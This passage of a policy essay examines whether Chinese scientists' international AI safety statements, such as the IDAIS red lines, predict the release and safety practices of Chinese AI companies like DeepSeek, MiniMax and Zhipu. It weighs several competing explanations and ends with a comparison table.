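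The choice of recipients could reflect either meaning of *anquan*. Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from criminals is a matter of safety. Giving it only to approved institutions in China may serve the same purpose, or it may be meant to ensure that China benefits from the tool and other countries don't. The same ambiguity arises with American companies, which have given their own government early access to models. Ma also writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly disclosed new restrictions on misuse. The article appeared in a state newspaper that presented the trend as evidence of Chinese companies' responsibility, so its factual details deserve more trust than its praise of the companies.

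### What the scientists had asked for

DeepSeek's L3 rule broadly resembles the Beijing signatories' March 2024 request that developers be required to show their systems won't cross a red line. Both would keep a model unpublished until someone has made the case for it. But DeepSeek has to convince only a committee of its own staff and can keep the evidence private, whereas the Venice signatories wanted a quantitative safety case that would satisfy the scientific community, and approval by independent experts.

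The scientists also had fixed thresholds in mind. In Venice they proposed capability levels that would trigger stronger checks on a model. Their Chinese association called in its founding document for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Such a threshold should stay the same regardless of who else has passed it. In London they wanted governments and developers to set the levels together and make them legally binding, whereas DeepSeek can change its own thresholds at any time.

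On model release, the companies came closest to the London advice. MiniMax's selected institutions somewhat resemble the vetted defenders to whom the signatories wanted developers to give access first, although a research institution may use the tool for purposes other than repairing flaws. DeepSeek has to consider a staged release for L2 models but doesn't have to carry one out. It prefers safeguards that survive publication, which addresses the signatories' complaint that protections on open models are fragile. It also says that it filters its training data, which the signatories recommended particularly for dangerous biological knowledge.

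The companies have not visibly met other requests. The Oxford and Beijing signatories wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but no such figure appears in accounts of DeepSeek's and MiniMax's measures. The Oxford signatories also wanted every copy of a model that crossed a red line shut down, but neither company could do that for every downloaded copy.

Nobody from DeepSeek or MiniMax had signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, but DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to publish conditions for withholding its own weights. An observer going by the signatures would have expected Zhipu to be first, since its chief executive and founder had both signed IDAIS statements and the company had also signed in Seoul. Zhipu entered the second half of 2026 with no published framework and an F for risk assessment, though it then let security partners test GLM-5.3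 before publishing the weights.

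## The arguments over whether the diplomacy is credible

People who find the scientists' diplomacy informative think the scientists matter because China's leaders listen to them and can tell the companies what to do. This argument doesn't depend on which companies' staff signed.

### From the scientists to the leaders to the companies

Set out in full, this argument has three premises:

1. China's leaders listen to the scientists about extreme AI risk.
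2. Once the leaders are persuaded, they order the companies to act.
3. The companies obey.

If all of that is true, the scientists' statements are a rough forecast of what the companies will do a few years later. The claim about orders is the weakest of these, and it is easy to overlook.

Several people make parts of this argument, but it is hard to find anyone who makes all of it. Matt Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that academics matter more to policy in China than in the United States. Company executives dominate the American debate, whereas Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape theirs, and academics fill the government's advisory bodies. But Sheehan didn't treat the academics as a guide to the companies, and he noted that China's leading AI companies published rather little safety research.

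Sheehan (2026) makes a narrower claim in the more recent *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't rely on their word alone, but a long conversation can show whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Understanding is harder to fake than concern, because an official who has never considered how to test a model for deception will presumably run out of answers after two or three questions. Sheehan calls this useful data about what the other side might do, when combined with an analysis of its interests. However, the talks provide this data only about the people who take part, and they seldom include anyone from Moonshot.

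Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said in *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that China's leaders use speeches and study sessions to tell the country its priorities. He said local officials study them, and investors and private companies pay close attention. This doesn't guarantee a coordinated response, he said, since people may interpret the same speech differently. He also thought Chinese entrepreneurs cared mainly about technological self-sufficiency, useful products and profit.

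MIRI has collected most of the quotations that someone making this argument would want. Of the thirteen entries in the October 2026 version, eight come from Chinese officials or from documents that the government issued or signed, five from scholars or their association, and none from a company executive. MIRI presents them as showing that the government and some prominent individuals want to coordinate on AI. Because MIRI was looking for promising signals, the collection is unlikely to include discouraging ones.

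There is decent evidence that China's leaders listen. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 used almost the same words about human control as Xue Lan's committee had two years earlier. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". That November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI undergoing an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and *Qiushi* didn't call for anyone to slow down.

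The best objection comes from Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Lee divides the powerful Chinese bodies into two camps. One wants control over information and society, and includes the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The other wants AI adopted quickly, and includes the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry. The academics, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others who worry about frontier risks appear to have far less institutional authority than either camp.

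Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He worried that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology. MIRI did not add him when it updated its collection a month later. Other observers have also found the scientists' influence limited. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that much of the academic debate has had little effect on policymaking. AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it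 a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Lee is right about who has the power, but the leaders could still be listening to people who have none. The Cyberspace Administration, which is among the strongest bodies on Lee's list, supervises the committee that writes China's AI safety framework, and Lee notes that the latest version recognises loss of control and biological risks. So the scientists' concerns have reached a regulator that can enforce things. The regulator may have learned of them from news reports about misbehaving AI agents, but that hardly matters for forecasting, since a barometer is useful without causing the rain. (A foreigner could then read the same news reports and skip the scientists.)

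There is much less evidence that the leaders give orders about extreme risk. In July 2024 a major party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan noticed that the call appeared alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and inferred that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. AI Frontiers reports that many observers expected China to create an institute to test frontier models. Instead, the scientists' association appeared in February 2025, and it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own in its first months.

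The government's programme for spreading AI through the economy is far more specific. According to Lee, it aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials can be held to account for missing those targets, but there is no comparable target for getting companies to hold back dangerous models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a leader's endorsement of talks between the two governments creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. The September 2026 summit between Xi and President Trump fits that description, since the White House announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither side agreed to slow anything down.

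The leaders could also be sincerely alarmed and still see no need for orders. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. The podcaster Nathan Labenz came to a similar view after two weeks in China in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he says the government believes it can regain control of a model after its release. It could tell cloud companies to stop running the model, remove it from the Chinese internet, and probably find an illicit operator from his electricity use. A leader who believed this might share all of Andrew Yao's fears and still let DeepSeek publish its weights, although he couldn't take any of these measures against a copy on a server abroad.

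Chinese companies do seem to obey government orders. Labenz recounts that for about six months in 2023, the government kept them from launching their chatbots while it wrote standards, and the companies waited. They now talk to the Cyberspace Administration weekly and sometimes daily. But these rules govern services offered to the public and do little about model weights, which were what worried the London signatories. Lee adds that a Chinese developer's most immediate fear is usually breaking a rule on political content, since that could endanger the business. The companies' obedience therefore makes their behaviour predictable mainly where the state already enforces rules.

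Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the leaders take a scientist's proposal seriously 80 percent of the time, turn such proposals into orders 30 percent of the time, and get compliance 90 percent of the time. A proposal would then reach the companies by this route about 22 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9). Perfect compliance would raise that only to 24 percent, while turning 80 percent of the proposals taken seriously into orders would raise it to about 58 percent. A foreign government that wants a forecast should therefore probably watch what the Cyberspace Administration is drafting more closely than the scientists' next statement.

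Scholars sometimes report on the companies directly. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, wrote in *Foreign Policy* that Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie had both recently spoken in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). According to the version Tsinghua University posted in September 2026, she said they stressed long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Three months later Liang's company, DeepSeek, published a policy on evaluating its models and withholding some weights. Her description of Liang has therefore held up fairly well, though this is only one case and the description was vague. She was also arguing for talks between the two governments, which gave her a reason to describe the companies as responsible.

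### Signatures that cost nothing

The sceptical argument is that the diplomacy is cheap talk, at least as far as the companies are concerned:

1. The scientists pay nothing for signing.
2. The people who decide on releases don't sign.
3. When companies make their own promises about *anquan*, they mainly mean political content.

If so, nothing in the statements or the pledges helps an outsider guess whether a company would hold back a dangerous model.

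China Media Project is the natural source for the premise about political content, but its researcher Alex Colville wrote in 2025 that the scientists were right to seek a dialogue on catastrophic risks. He criticized Western observers, naming Sheehan, Scott Singer, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, for believing that China's idea of AI safety was converging with theirs.

Chinese scientists take some risk when they sign safety statements alongside Western scientists. People in China told Labenz that some of their compatriots regard AI safety as a Western psychological operation to slow the country down, and those compatriots could use a professor's signature against him. The risk is presumably small for someone as eminent as Yao, but it could be real for a younger scholar. However, the scientist takes that risk whether or not DeepSeek plans to be careful, so a sceptic can accept that signing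 is risky and still doubt the companies.

The claim that the people who release models don't sign safety statements is mostly correct. The chief exception is Zhipu, whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines, but his signature doesn't help the diplomacy much. The red lines rule out self-improvement without a person's explicit approval and help, yet jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That could still be compatible with the red line if Zhipu's staff approve every round, although full self-training seems to leave little room for the human help it also requires. If Zhang's signature was such a weak guide to Zhipu's plans, the missing signatures of Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin may not matter much.

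Colville bases his case about political content partly on dates. The Cyberspace Administration had been preparing its standards on generative AI since February 2024, so the companies that signed the AIIA commitments that December already knew what the regulator meant by red-teaming. He also points out that Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet its model produced a statement that there was "no such thing" as a democratisation process in Taiwan. Two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, so the same people in China may well work on both meanings of *anquan*.

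That doesn't show the companies care only about the political meaning, and the state evidently has both meanings in mind. China Media Project itself published an interview in which the interviewee said the Third Plenum had referred to AI safety as a matter of public safety, not content. Tse mentions that in February 2025 the government added AI to its national emergency plan, alongside biological security and natural disasters.

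Company conduct since then is a better reply. DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights, MiniMax's limits on M4 and Zhipu's staged release all concern hacking, weapons or loss of control, and a company that wanted only to satisfy the censors could have skipped them. The Cognitive Revolution also cites a July 2026 review by Concordia AI, which found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model. This is compatible with the much lower figure of 3.6 percent that SemiAnalysis found, because Concordia AI counts a company that has published one evaluation, however many models it releases without one.

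The change is uneven. Managers at one large technology company insisted to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks and said an AI agent briefed them daily on the American safety debate. He promised not to name them, so outsiders can't hold them accountable for these claims. He also thought the startups, which publish many of the strongest open models, put less effort into safety than the established firms. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

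Colville may have been right about what the companies meant in December 2024, but his account covers only part of what they were doing two years later. A sceptic about the diplomacy can accept all this, because outsiders learned about DeepSeek's conditions from DeepSeek and about M4 from MiniMax, and would have learned just as much if no professor had signed anything.

### Academics warn in the West too

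A third argument is that there is nothing here to explain:

1. In the West, too, academics give the warnings and companies build the models.
2. If the same split exists in both places, it isn't a sign of bad faith in China.

Labenz comes closest to holding this. He found the two countries' safety researchers so alike that he joked the Chinese ones are "just like us". Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found a similar likeness in the wider debate. Chinese officials pushed back against the September calls for a slowdown, but Chinese technology and policy people, much like Americans, were sceptical of the calls without rejecting them. In both countries, the government also disagrees with its scientists. Lee quotes Trump as saying before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position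 too.

American companies barely appear on the IDAIS lists, which supports the claim that academics lead the warnings in the West, but the lists leave out most of what those companies say. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Amodei, Altman and Musk all backed a slowdown in September 2026. Because these men can tell their staff to delay a model, Amodei is clearly speaking for a frontier AI company when he says that AI should advance more slowly.

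Whether the companies then did what their leaders' words implied is another matter. By July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. As Labenz tells it, Anthropic gave up its firm if-then commitments because it couldn't meet them and thought that stopping would hand the future to worse actors. Its new policy, in a phrase he borrows, amounts to "trust us". (Anthropic sponsors his podcast, so he had some reason to be kinder.)

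The September call is too recent to judge with confidence. Three days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. In his post, reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but believed that Anthropic was trying its best. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times columnist called the slowdown's slogan, "pace the frontier", incredibly hollow. If OpenAI and Anthropic go through with the slowdown they reportedly announced in early December, Amodei's essay will have been a fairly good forecast, with a delay of about three months.

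American experience is therefore a reason not to expect too much from a founder's signature, since what even the people who control releases say has not reliably predicted restraint. But outsiders can compare a chief executive's promise with his company's next model, and can embarrass him if the two don't match. They can't do that to Yao when DeepSeek publishes something dangerous, because he had no say in it.

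The split also has different causes in the two countries. Labenz explains that American safety research began in nonprofits, where a few people with an unpopular idea needed only one rich patron. The Chinese government restricts nonprofits much more tightly, so most of the equivalent work is done in universities by professors who have careers to protect. One professor who had published a lot on safety told him that colleagues had not read *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the near future of AI, and called it "too political". Labenz thinks the companies leave safety standards to the government. He guesses that the Chinese signatories in Seoul never published their own frameworks because doing so might have seemed like overstepping. DeepSeek has since published a policy without any obvious trouble, so the guess either was wrong or is no longer true.

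A second division of labour is between the countries. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American work on alignment and security. Labenz heard people reason that if American models had been available for a year without a disaster, a Chinese model of the same ability was probably safe to publish. This explains the companies' silence without assuming bad faith. But the reasoning is less reassuring than it sounds, because the American model stayed behind a company's filters, while anyone can retrain the Chinese one. A follower also can't rely on the leader's experience once it has caught up, which MiniMax believes it has done in some kinds of hacking.

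The argument is partly right. A split between people who warn about AI and people who build it is common, and the split in China isn't evidence of deceit. But that doesn't mean outsiders can treat the two countries alike, because people who control AI releases give some of the warnings in the United States and hardly any in China.

### Does Beijing want it this way?

A less innocent explanation for the split is that it suits Beijing. Respected scientists reassure foreigners that China takes the danger seriously, while the companies stay free to publish whatever they like.

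Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the benefits to China are real. They describe Chinese diplomats as on an "offensive" to shape international AI standards. They expect China to gain politically and in reputation, its exporters to enter foreign markets more easily, and American firms to face higher costs. As one example, they cite an April 2026 panel on Capitol Hill where two Chinese experts joined Senator Bernie Sanders by video, and they describe the experts as "touting" China's contributions to AI safety.

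MIRI lists what appears to be the same panel as a promising signal. It quotes Zeng Yi as saying that nobody has scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, and Xue Lan as saying that existing agreements are fragmented. Zeng's remark does little to promote Chinese AI, since it applies to Chinese superintelligence as much as to American. But the panel could have improved China's reputation whatever he said, and it could have done that and still been a promising signal.

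Some facts do suggest a deliberate plan. The scientists' association was launched in Paris, and several months later it still had no website in Chinese, which is odd for an organisation that hopes to influence companies in Beijing. AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing, so the state endorsed the association but apparently did not fund it. China-linked groups have also tried to sway the American debate on AI by other means. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) relays an OpenAI report about covert influence operations that used OpenAI's models. These operations show an interest in what Americans think about AI, but they have no known connection to the scientists, and OpenAI has its own reasons to publicise foreign interference in a debate that affects its business.

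Other facts are hard to reconcile with the view that the scientists' concern merely serves diplomacy. Huang Tiejun was writing about superhuman machines in 2015, before any diplomacy of this kind existed. Zeng helped the Future of Life Institute produce the index in which DeepSeek got an F. If officials had wanted to keep the companies uncommitted, they could have stopped Zhipu from signing in Seoul or Tang Jie from signing the call for red lines, and there is no sign that they tried. Chinese people who don't take part in the diplomacy also discuss the subject. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese coverage of four Western essays on superintelligence and found urgent and credible summaries, though writers often avoided party control and competition with the United States.

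Those omissions suggest that the split between scientists and companies is neither fully planned nor accidental. Wang argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of control rather than consent. If founders have learned to avoid prominence and professors have a recognised role as advisers, the split will appear without anyone planning it. Officials may then find it convenient and leave it alone. This seems the most likely explanation because it requires no secret coordination and explains why a few executives have signed statements without getting into trouble.

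Better evidence could show that Chinese AI companies are being deliberately kept out of international safety diplomacy. The most direct would be an instruction telling companies to stay out of international commitments, or a reliable account of who kept DeepSeek and Moonshot from addressing the Security Council. An official refusal of a founder's request to join IDAIS would also suggest that the exclusion is deliberate.

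Outsiders can also watch what the scientists ask for at home. If the split is a performance, they would be expected to go easy on Chinese companies when they speak or write in Chinese, and to drop the subject when it stops being useful abroad. If they are sincere and acting independently, some of them should be pressing for domestic rules that would cost DeepSeek or Alibaba money, such as a legal duty to test model weights before publishing them. The Chinese government's response would then matter more than the request. If it praised such rules in London but repeatedly blocked them at home, that would be hard to excuse. Sheehan offers another test, for the officials. If they offer safety measures only in exchange for looser American controls on chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away, because a half-hearted concession won't make anyone's models safe.

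The table sets the three arguments, and the claim of design, against what had happened by early December 2026.

| Argument | What to expect if it is right | Facts that fit | Facts that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders pass the scientists' concerns on to the companies | State rules that resemble the scientists' requests, and companies that follow them | Xi adopted the wording on human control two years after Xue's committee; companies waited when the state held up launches in 2023 | The state's rules cover services more than weights; its firm targets are for adoption |
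| The diplomacy is cheap talk | Companies behave the same whatever the scientists sign | Most releases came without safety results; Zhipu wants a "fully self-training" model despite its chief executive's signature | DeepSeek and Zhipu use risk categories from Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| The division of labour is ordinary | A similar split in the United States, and a similar gap between words and conduct | Few American company staff signed IDAIS statements; American companies weakened their pledges to pause | American chief executives warn in public, and Chinese ones rarely do |
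| Beijing keeps the split on purpose | Officials hold companies back from commitments, and scientists spare Chinese companies | The association had no staff, budget or Chinese website in its first months | Zhipu signed in Seoul; Zeng helped grade DeepSeek; DeepSeek published limits on its own releases |
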